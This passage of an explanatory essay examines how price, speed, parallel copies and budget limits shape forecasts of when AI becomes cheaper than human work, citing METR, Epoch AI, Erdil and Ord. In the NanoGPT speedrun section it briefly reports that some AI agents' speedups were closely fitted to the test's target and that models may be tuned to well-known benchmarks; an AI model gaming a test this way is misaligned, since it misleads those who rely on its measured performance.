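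Economists already use simpler versions of this measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines the share of tasks that firms can automate as the share for which an AI agent costs less than the human wage. Alpay and Alpay weight tasks by volume and count those on which the agent gives a positive net benefit. The share above combines the two and includes both the bill and the price of delay.

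Weighting projects by pay roughly halves the best AI agent's score in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 240 real freelance projects. The best agent did 2.5% of the projects as well as the professional, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls if a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. They treat a failed AI attempt as infinitely expensive, so the client pays the professional instead. The measure doesn't include time, so for the report alone the slow system would produce an autoflation of 90%, even for a client who can't wait 35 days. If the calculation used total costs instead of bills, the saving would be about 73% for a client with a v of $20 and zero for one with a v of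 $300.

The index's main score, the automation rate, is closer to a measure of human-level performance at any cost. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% at the index's launch. The Center allowed the model up to 24 hours and $150 per project. Half of the professionals' projects cost $200 or less, so the model may have cost more than the person on some of the projects it completed, and the 15.8% does not measure the share of projects on which it was better value.

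A question based on the share could ask whether AI will be the better buy for at least 90% of the work in a fixed sample of 1,000 paid tasks by a certain date. The organisers would need to:

1. Choose the tasks before forecasting begins, and record what each person charged, how long delivery took, and the client's v or deadline.
2. On the resolution date, give each task to the best AI systems on sale, allowing a different system for each task.
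3. Have human experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the person's.
4. Count the tasks on which an acceptable AI result has the lower total cost, weighted by the pay recorded at the start.

FDOT's *A+B Bidding* explains that Florida's transport department sets the dollar value of a day before it advertises a project, so nobody can adjust it later to favour a particular bidder. The organisers should likewise fix both v and the pay in advance, then adjust them for inflation.

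Human judges would make the question expensive to resolve, but they seem necessary for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that estimated the automation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. An error that large could easily change how the question resolves.

The 90% threshold is as arbitrary as a limit of five times human cost. Forecasters could avoid it by predicting the share itself for several dates. They could also give separate figures for work where the winning system is slower than the person and work where it costs more.

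## One system at many settings

The same AI system could produce both the $400 report that takes 35 days and the $12,000 report that takes one day. A company can run the same trained model for hundreds of users at once or for a handful, let it reason for a minute or for hours, and put one copy or fifty on a task. Each choice changes the price or the delivery time, and some also change the quality. "Cheap but slow" may therefore describe only the chosen setting, and a forecaster who tests a single setting can misjudge the system.

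### Why serving many users at once is cheaper

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers fixed in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what this costs, starting with a model that fits on one chip:

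time per token = max(N × p / B, 2 × N × b / C)

chip time per token = time per token / b

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of users in the batch. B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it does per second. The first term in the brackets is the reading time and the second is the arithmetic time. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the speed.

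One example is a model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each, running on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that Erdil assumes costs $2 an hour. At its full rated speed, the chip each second reads 3.3 trillion bytes and does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

1. Reading the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, whether one user is waiting or 300.
2. The arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds for each user.
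3. With one user, the chip spends nearly all its time reading. That user gets about 206 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $2.70.
4. With 100 users, a single reading serves all of them. Each still gets 206 tokens a second, but a million tokens now cost 2.7 cents.
5. At about 303 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Adding more users slows everyone down and saves nothing.

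In this simplest case, there is no trade-off between cost and speed. Below 303 users, a bigger batch lowers the cost without making anyone wait longer. A provider that offered a premium service with only 50 users per chip would charge more for the same speed.

The trade-off between cost and speed appears when a provider splits a model across several chips to make it faster. Each chip then has fewer parameters to read, but the chips must exchange intermediate results several times in every layer, and each extra user adds to the data they exchange. To keep these exchanges short, the provider has to use small batches, which leaves fewer users to pay for the time the chips spend reading parameters. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slower to arrive.

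Long texts add a cost that a larger batch can't spread across users. The model stores data about each user's text so far and has to reread it for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, a text of 100,000 tokens requires 36 gigabytes of this data per user, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model itself. With more than about seven users, the chips spend longer reading the users' data than reading the parameters. Erdil estimates that rereading this data costs about $6 per million tokens, regardless of the number of users.

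A given type of hardware also limits how fast a model can run, regardless of spending. Messages between chips take time, so splitting the model across more chips eventually adds more delay than it removes. In Erdil's full calculation, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, reaches at most 122 tokens a second, using 48 chips. An economical set-up with eight chips delivers 61 tokens a second for $1.31 per million tokens, so paying more could at most double its speed.

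Both of those speeds already assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This doesn't change the quality of the output. For a less compressed version of the same Llama model, Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

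These are theoretical estimates, although Erdil found that they roughly matched the speeds and prices on the market in 2024. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how demand affected the cost per token on a rented server with two H100s. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Much of the difference comes from unused chip capacity at low demand, so a new system with few customers could look expensive even if it would be cheap at full load.

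### What OpenAI charges for speed

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. The table gives the prices for GPT-6 Astra per million tokens of input (the text a user sends) and output (the text the model writes).

| Service | Input | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $5 | $25 | Results within 24 hours |
| Standard | $10 | $50 | Normal |
| Fast | $20 | $100 | Up to 2.5 times faster than Standard |
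| Ultrafast | $60 | $300 | Faster than Fast |

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the prices in the first three rows. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the speed in the third row, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee speed for this model. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, where $60 and $300 appear to be the Ultrafast prices. Requests with very long inputs cost more. OpenAI also sells Flex, a service at Batch prices that responds more slowly and is sometimes unavailable, but it plans to retire Flex and won't offer it for new models.

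Suppose a model writes the report in 35 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. At Standard speed, each step takes an hour. At Batch, each step takes a full day, and the whole report costs $400. Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a software company's blog post, puts Ultrafast at up to 14 times Standard speed for another OpenAI model. If that also holds here, and Fast reaches its maximum, the four services give these results:

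| Service | Price | Cost ratio | Delivery | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $400 | 0.1 | 35 days | 5 |
| Standard | $800 | 0.2 | 35 hours | 0.21 |
| Fast | $1,600 | 0.4 | 14 hours | 0.08 |
| Ultrafast | $4,800 | 1.2 | 2.5 hours | 0.015 |

The same model, doing the same work to the same standard, is cheap but slow at Batch and fast but expensive at Ultrafast. At Standard and Fast, it is both cheaper and faster than the person. A tester who used Batch to save money would conclude that the model takes five times as long as a person, and one who used Ultrafast would conclude that it costs more. Their measurements would be correct, but they would be wrong to reject the model under a definition that limits cost and time, because it meets both limits at other settings.

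A fair rule is to accept a system if at least one setting meets every limit at once. If different settings could meet different limits, a company could advertise the Batch price and the Ultrafast speed for the same model.

The intermediate settings also leave no client with a reason to hire the person, who was previously the best choice for clients with a moderate price of delay. Moving from Batch to Standard costs $400 and saves about 33.5 days, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than $12 to get the report a day sooner. Moving from Standard to Fast is worthwhile above about $910 a day, and from Fast to Ultrafast above about $6,700.

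This result depends on why the system is slow. If each step takes a day because the model waits for a laboratory test, paying for Fast makes almost no difference. Forecasters who read that a system takes 35 days should find out how much of that time a faster, more expensive setting could remove.

List prices also reflect commercial decisions. OpenAI will charge three times the Standard rate for Ultrafast on two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, until the end of February 2027, and six times from March 1. If the same multiples applied to the report, its price would rise from $2,400 to $4,800 and its cost ratio from 0.6 to 1.2. A forecast that resolved on price alone could come true in February and fail in March without any change in the technology.

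Prices do not directly measure how much users value speed. Erdil inferred from 2024 market data that the value of a token rose with roughly the cube of its speed. By that estimate, output that arrives 2.5 times faster is worth almost 16 times as much, yet OpenAI charges only twice as much for it. If the estimate still held, nearly everyone should use Fast. OpenAI still sells Standard and Batch, which suggests that many users value speed much less.

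### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The choice of service changes how quickly and cheaply a model produces the same answer. Other settings produce a better answer but take more time and money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. At higher levels, a model typically writes more tokens of reasoning before it answers. It writes them one after another, so doubling the reasoning roughly doubles the wait. It also roughly doubles the bill for output.

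Repeated attempts can run side by side, so they raise the bill without necessarily adding to the wait. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − R)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a low-effort setting costs $40 per attempt and writes an acceptable report 20% of the time. Ten attempts run in parallel take as long as one, cost $400, and have an 89% chance of producing at least one acceptable report. But someone has to review the reports to find it. At OpenAI's estimate of $86 per review for professional tasks, reviewing all ten costs $860, more than twice the cost of writing them.

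Repeated attempts are therefore most useful when answers are easy to check, as they often are in programming. METR's July 2026 note on metrics cites results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding contests. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to 0% with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. The first 1,000 attempts raised accuracy to a useful level, but roughly doubling that took about a thousand times as many.

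The same note cites a 2024 study in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. But when answers couldn't be checked automatically, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

Since effort and repetition change quality, a comparison at equal quality has to use the cheapest setting that is good enough. A model may have a cost ratio of 2 when it writes a simple letter at maximum effort, even though it could write the letter just as well at low effort for a tenth of the price. On a difficult legal brief, the low setting may never be good enough, so a cost ratio can be calculated only for the expensive setting.

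### Splitting one report among copies

Several copies of a system can work on different parts of a report, which reduces latency as well as raising throughput. But some of the work can't be shared. One copy may have to plan the report before the others start and edit their drafts after they finish. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting time:

time with n copies = time that can't be shared + time that can be shared / n

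Suppose the slow system spends all 35 days working, and copies of it can share 80% of the work, or 28 days. The remaining 7 days of work can't be shared.

| Copies | Delivery | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 days | 5 |
| 2 | 21 days | 3 |
| 5 | 12.6 days | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 days | 1.4 |
| 28 | 8 days | 1.14 |
| Unlimited | 7 days | 1 |

The first nine extra copies save more than 25 days, but adding more copies after that can save at most another 2.8. As copies are added, the delivery time approaches seven days, which happens to be exactly the person's delivery time, so no finite number of copies would quite match it. If copies could share 81% of the work instead of 80%, 81 of them would finish in seven days. Whether a system meets a strict time limit can therefore depend on a small difference in how much of the task its copies can share.

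If the copies only divide the work, the total bill stays at $400. In practice, each copy would need to read the client's instructions and background material. If that costs $20 per extra copy, ten copies bring the bill to $580, far below the person's $4,000. Clients would get the report 25 days sooner for an extra $180, or about $7 for each day saved. Going from ten copies to 28 would cost another $360 and save 1.8 days, or $200 for each day saved.

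Coordination can also take time. If each copy added a tenth of a day of coordination, the fastest team would have about 17 copies, and a larger team would finish later. In Erdil's calculation, the same kind of delay limits how many chips can usefully share a model.

A faster service shortens the work that copies can't share. If all the time is spent generating tokens, ten copies running 2.5 times faster would finish in about 3.9 days instead of 9.8 days. At double the price per token, the bill would be $1,160. The system would cost less than a third as much as the person and take little more than half as long.

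The person should be allowed help too. If ten equally good writers could share 80% of the person's seven days of work, they would finish in just under two days. The time ratio is 1.4 when ten copies are compared with one person, but 5 again when they are compared with ten people. The first comparison suits a client who would only ever hire one writer, while the second is fairer for a company that could assign a whole department.

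### The same budget or the same result

With so many settings, an AI system has a range of results that depends on how much someone spends, and so does a person. METR's note describes each as a curve, with spending on one axis and the score on the other. There are two simple ways to compare the curves:

- **Score at a fixed budget:** give both the same amount of money or time and see who does better.
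- **Budget at a fixed score:** choose a result and see who reaches it for less. This is the comparison behind the cost ratio.

A fixed budget works well if extra spending barely changes the score. If the score keeps rising, changing the budget can change which model scores highest. Some testers deliberately set a low budget. METR quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons (how long a task, in skilled-human time, they can complete at a given success rate). Such a limit helps distinguish models, but it doesn't show what they could do with a larger budget.

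Comparing systems at a fixed score, like using the cost ratio, gives no figure for an agent that never reaches that score. METR also cites a 2026 study that found newer models improved mainly by succeeding at more tasks, and more reliably, and less by doing the same work more cheaply. A new model may therefore achieve results its predecessor couldn't at any price, so describing it as a cheaper version of the old one would miss most of the improvement.

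Measuring a whole curve is hard because an AI agent may work differently depending on its budget, just as a person who knows they have a week works differently from one who has a day. What an agent has produced $1,000 into a $10,000 run doesn't necessarily show what it would have produced with a budget of $1,000 from the start.

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from METR, is an early example of human and AI curves crossing. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of AI code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Whether those agents were above human level therefore depends on how much time each side was given.

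The agents used 2024 models, so the crossing point is certainly out of date. Equal time also doesn't mean equal cost, since an hour of an agent's work may be much cheaper than an hour of an expert's. METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, uses money instead of time. It is the highest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people with the same budget.

An agent can beat people on a $1,000 budget but lose to them on a $10,000 budget, even if the larger budget is spent on running it ten times. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run mostly rediscovers what the first one found, while people continue to find new kinds.

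### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR first estimated how much people have to spend to make it faster still:

1. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%.
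2. It had an AI model read the code and discussion behind each improvement and estimate the hours of work involved. The model's estimates for those six were about 37% below the contributors' own, so METR scaled its estimates up.
3. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then gave the task to six AI models, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It capped each run at $10,000 over five days, including the cost of both the model and the chips it used for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

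The best result came from Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster. At its horizon of $3,300, it was roughly level with people, who would achieve a gain of about 1.3% at the estimated human rate. Spending $10,000 on people would yield about 4% at that rate, while Opus 4.8 stayed near 1.5%. In these runs, no AI system reached 4% at any price.

The $3,300 horizon is the point at which the agent and the person are equally good value, so choosing the agent there saves nothing, but a client can save money by switching to people earlier. For example, if an agent achieves the first 1% for $1,000 and then slows down, a sensible client stops there and pays people for the rest, which saves $1,500. METR describes a separate measure for this saving, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

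How much should anyone trust the $3,300? METR shows that it depends heavily on the human rate:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure is higher than the $10,000 limit on each run, so it appears to rest on the assumption that further spending would have achieved nothing.

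The human rate could easily be too low. One of the two contributors said he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours the contributors reported for the six improvements. If everyone had spent similar uncounted time, the human price of a 1% gain would roughly double, and the agents' horizons would rise.

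METR lists other reasons for caution. Its set-up was probably wasteful, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would change the horizons only modestly. The starting record already included some work by AI, which may have left the agents with fewer easy gains. But the agents' developers may have trained them on this task, which would make them look better than they are.

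The improvements also differed in quality. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes worked only because they were closely fitted to the test's target. The horizons in the table don't reflect these differences, so brittle changes count as much as ones that people would keep.

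The experiment covers agents working alone, but people often use AI in their work, and a person with an agent may do better than either alone. It also covers only one task, on which progress is steady and easy to measure. In research where a breakthrough comes only after months of failure, neither curve would be smooth enough to show a reliable crossing point.

Even a perfectly measured expenditure horizon would leave out delivery time. The agents had five days. At 16 hours for each 1%, a person would need about 24 hours of work, or three working days, to match the best agent's 1.5%. METR suggests that a similar horizon could use calendar time. Another option is to add the price of delay to each side's spending, as a client choosing between reports would.

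A definition that requires AI to be "cheaper than people" should therefore state the size of the job, since Opus 4.8 was cheaper only for a small speedup. A forecasting question could require AI to match people at every budget up to, say, $1 million, which would exclude agents that make only the easy improvements. Once agents outperform people at every budget, they no longer have a finite expenditure horizon, but the cost of reaching a fixed score can still show how far ahead they are.

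### When a test stops at $300 or 72 hours

Limits on money and time also affect scores on tests that count how many problems an AI system solves. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ran its FrontierMath Erdős test with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each problem. A model that would have found a proof for $310 gets the same score on that problem as one that would never have found it.

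Spending $300 evenly over 72 hours works out at about $4.17 an hour. A system that costs more per hour runs out of money first, and one that costs less runs out of time. The choice of service can therefore change which problems a model solves. Take three invented problems and a model that runs at either Standard speed or Fast, which costs twice as much and takes 2.5 times less time:

| Problem | At Standard | Result | At Fast | Result |
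|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100, 100 hours | Out of time | $200, 40 hours | Solved |
| B | $200, 60 hours | Solved | $400, 24 hours | Out of money |
| C | $200, 80 hours | Out of time | $400, 32 hours | Out of money |

The model can solve all three problems, but only one within the limits on either service. Raising the money limit to $400 increases the count on Fast to three and doesn't change the count on Standard. If the time limit is raised to 100 hours instead, Standard's count rises to three while Fast's stays at one. With the original limits, a tester could also report two by choosing the better service for each problem.

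A model may also solve a hard problem in some runs and not in others. OpenAI reported its model's chance of solving another Erdős problem, on distances between points, at different amounts of computation. This is more informative than reporting only that the model solved the problem, because readers can see how much the result depended on the computing budget.

Any test of hard problems needs a spending limit to be affordable. But $300 buys only three hours from someone who charges $100 an hour, and few mathematicians would expect to finish a research-level problem in that time. A model that fails at $300 might succeed with a larger budget and still cost far less than the people who might eventually solve the problem. To find out, a tester would need to raise the limit towards what those people would cost and report how many problems the model solves at several budgets along the way.

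## How long an expensive system stays expensive

The fast system writes its report for $12,000, three times what the person charges. A forecast with no cost limit counts that system at once, while a forecast that requires human cost has to wait until the price falls to $4,000. The length of the wait depends on the cost ratio and on how quickly the price falls:

years to parity = ln(cost ratio) / ln(yearly price-fall factor)

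Parity means a cost ratio of 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. A price that drops each year to a fifth of the previous year's level has a price-fall factor of 5.

| Cost ratio on arrival | Price falls 2 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the fast system) | 1.6 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
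| 50,000 | 15.6 years | 6.7 years | 4.7 years |

The last row compares a machine that costs ten billion dollars a year, the extreme case that AI Impacts allows, with a person who earns $200,000 a year. Even that machine's cost would fall to the person's salary in under seven years if prices fell at least fivefold a year.

The formula also gives the time between meeting a looser cost limit and meeting a stricter one, where the cost ratio is the looser limit divided by the stricter. Tightening the limit from five times human cost to human cost makes the forecast date 0.7 to 1 year later at the two faster rates.

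The three forecasters described earlier expected the same machines but answered 2030, 2033 and 2036. If the fast system arrived in 2030 and its price fell fivefold a year, it would be faster than the person and cost no more by late 2030, and all three answers would fall within a year of each other. The six-year spread is possible only if the fast system's price falls by no more than about 17% a year.

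### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the AI system's price falls at a constant rate while the quality of its work and the person's price stay the same. If competition from AI halved what the person charges, the cost ratio would double, and parity would arrive four to five months later at the two faster rates of decline.

A more serious assumption is that every part of the cost falls at the same rate. Suppose $3,000 of the fast system's $12,000 pays an expert to check the report, and that fee stays the same. To bring the total down to $4,000, the other $9,000 has to fall to $1,000, a factor of 9 instead of 3. That takes 1 to 1.4 years instead of 0.5 to 0.7. If the check costs $4,000 or more, lower model costs alone can't bring the system to parity.

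### The price of a given score

The best evidence on the rate comes from benchmarks, because a score gives a fixed standard of quality. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025:

1. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on the market at the time, taken from archived web pages.
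2. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a client looking for value would not choose it.
3. They fitted a trend to the remaining prices that controls for the score, so the effect of the date is the yearly fall at constant quality.

The table adds what their estimates imply for a system that starts at 100 times human cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% confidence interval | Years to close a ratio of 100 |
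|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 2.8 (1.9 to 5.1) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.8) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 3 (1.3 to never) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes rising prices. This uncertainty is unfortunate because fixing software is more like paid work than answering exam questions is.

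How fast the price falls also depends on the score. It fell by a factor of 31 per year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, and by a factor of 1.7 among those with the lowest. The faster rate is probably more relevant to forecasts about systems at the edge of what AI can do.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a later analysis from Epoch AI, found an even faster average decline. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 each year. In one example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

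Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a newly reached score falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, a system that starts at 5 times a person's cost would match it in about five months, and one that starts at 100 times would take about 16 months. At a constant factor of 13 a year, they would take about eight months and 22 months. Because of the slowdown, a system that still costs five times as much as a person after two years would need about another year.

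Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall in price would then come from shrinking profit margins.

The cost of paid work may also fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the full Epoch report acknowledges that companies may tune models to well-known tests. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's post expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. OpenAI's GDPval figures support that expectation, since the reviewer's pay made up most of the cost when a person checked each result.

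### The price of a completed task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. It covers the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each score. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark results, then estimates how the price per token changed for a given capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. At that rate, a fivefold cost gap would take just over three years to close, and a hundredfold gap would take nine.

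Much of the difference comes from what the two kinds of study measure. A client who needs a certain quality can pick the cheapest model that provides it, so a forecast of parity should use that model's price instead of the market's. The slower decline in market prices is still a reason to doubt that every AI service will become ten times cheaper each year. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough to allow a modest fall.

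A price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a task needs. If tokens become half as expensive but a new model uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling across the market because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

Zhu has since withdrawn that claim. The revised version's main estimate is that the price per completed task fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, but the 95% interval runs from a 4.3-fold fall to a 1.9-fold rise. Two other estimates point to a rise, but their intervals also include no change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

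These results don't contradict Roodman and Bye's figure of 13 times either, because Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score in Epoch's data. A better test would record token use every month and follow the cheapest system that completes each task.

### Ord's case for rising hourly costs

Forecasters can't infer what a new ability will cost when it first appears from the falling price of an existing one. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argues that the most capable agents may be getting more expensive relative to people. If so, METR's time horizons would increasingly show what is possible rather than what is practical, a situation he compares to Formula 1 racing.

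Ord's measure is an "hourly" cost, in which the hours are those a person would need:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that task in human hours

If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If horizons triple but the cost of reaching them grows tenfold, the hourly cost grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

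Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR keeps running a model well after more spending has stopped helping, to be sure of finding its best performance. He instead used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on one diagonal line, and lines for lower hourly costs are further left. For each model, he found the leftmost diagonal that its curve touches. He calls the point of contact the "sweet spot", because it gives the model's lowest hourly cost. Past that point, doubling the spending less than doubles the length of task the model can do.

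At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. A human software engineer costs $120 on the same chart. Longer tasks cost the agents much more:

- Grok 4 rises from $0.40 an hour to $13 by the time its curve flattens.
- GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so it spends about 25 times as much on a task less than three times as long.
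- o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, or $525 for a task that a person would do for $180.

The cost ratio for o3 is therefore about 2.9 per attempt. Half the attempts fail, so the ratio is about 5.8 per correct result, even if checking is free and retries work.

Across the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs, even at the sweet spots. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend.

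He also lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he didn't plot their hourly costs against their release dates. Some models give their answers only when the budget has nearly run out, which distorts their curves. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models appear to be estimates based on o1, an older model, so he thinks the true costs could be several times lower. This matters a lot because o3 and GPT-5 are the models whose costs reach or exceed the human price.

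Dividing an agent's spending per task by its time horizon may also exaggerate its hourly cost. METR estimates a horizon from tasks of many lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it. Suppose an agent spends $5 on each one-hour task and $100 on each eight-hour task, and needs some successes on the long ones to reach a two-hour horizon. Dividing $100 by two hours gives $50 an hour, but the agent actually costs $5 an hour on the short tasks and $12.50 an hour on the long ones.

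### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that all the models in Ord's analysis of hourly costs were among the best available when they came out. His chart therefore can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards.

Epoch estimated that this cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year.

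Epoch AI also imagines the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a price of $50,000. At the fastest rate, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge $20,000, the AI would become the cheaper choice in about five months.

Epoch thinks the fall in cost might slow. Models may need a minimum size to be generally capable, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

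Ord is right that a new ability can arrive at a high cost ratio, and Epoch is right that the ratio then tends to fall quickly. Findings from Gundlach and colleagues fit both claims. Running the best model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. That increase doesn't prove that cost ratios rose, because people also charge more for harder work.

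If cost ratios on arrival are rising, Epoch's reply reduces Ord's problem without removing it. Suppose the first system to reach each year's milestone costs three times as much, relative to people, as the first system to reach the previous year's, and that each system's price falls tenfold a year after it arrives. Each year of progress then adds ln(3)/ln(10), or about 0.48 years, to the wait for cost parity. If new systems cost the same as people today, a milestone that AI first reaches in five years will reach cost parity in about 7.4 years. If prices fall fivefold a year instead, it will take about 8.4 years.

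A forecaster who extends METR's trend to predict when AI will be cheaper than people should therefore check whether newer systems have higher cost ratios at release. Ord's chart is too small and its prices too doubtful to establish this, but a fast fall in prices after release doesn't rule it out.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, the lighter configuration of the o3 preview had a cost ratio of about 5.2 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If the price of achieving its score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the formula gives parity between September and December 2025.

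The heavier configuration's cost ratio of about 912 would take 3 to 4.2 years to fall to 1, putting parity between late 2027 and early 2029. Gundlach and colleagues cite a price of about $3,000 per puzzle instead of $4,560. Using their price would move these dates only two or three months earlier, so the formula isn't very sensitive to errors in the starting price.

The rate matters far more, and 5 to 10 times a year is probably much too slow for the heavier configuration. At that rate, the 725-fold fall on GPQA-Diamond would have taken 2.9 to 4.1 years, but it took less than 18 months. There is also reason to expect a sharp fall here because the heavier configuration gained only 12 percentage points from its extra computation, so a model that was slightly better to begin with could reach the same score without it.

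A later model that scores 98% for less than $5 a puzzle has beaten both configurations at the human price. Its release date is the latest possible date of parity, because a weaker model might already have matched either configuration's score for $5.

### A forecast that depends on the cost limit

Adding a cost limit to a milestone can also lower the probability of reaching it by a fixed date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and got 0.4%.

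The condition that running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent has a probability of 16%, the lowest of the ten, so it lowers the forecast more than any other condition. If it were certain, the overall estimate would rise more than sixfold, to 2.5%. The outcome would still be very unlikely because of the other nine conditions, which include inventing the right algorithms, building cheap robots, and avoiding wars that disrupt the supply of chips.

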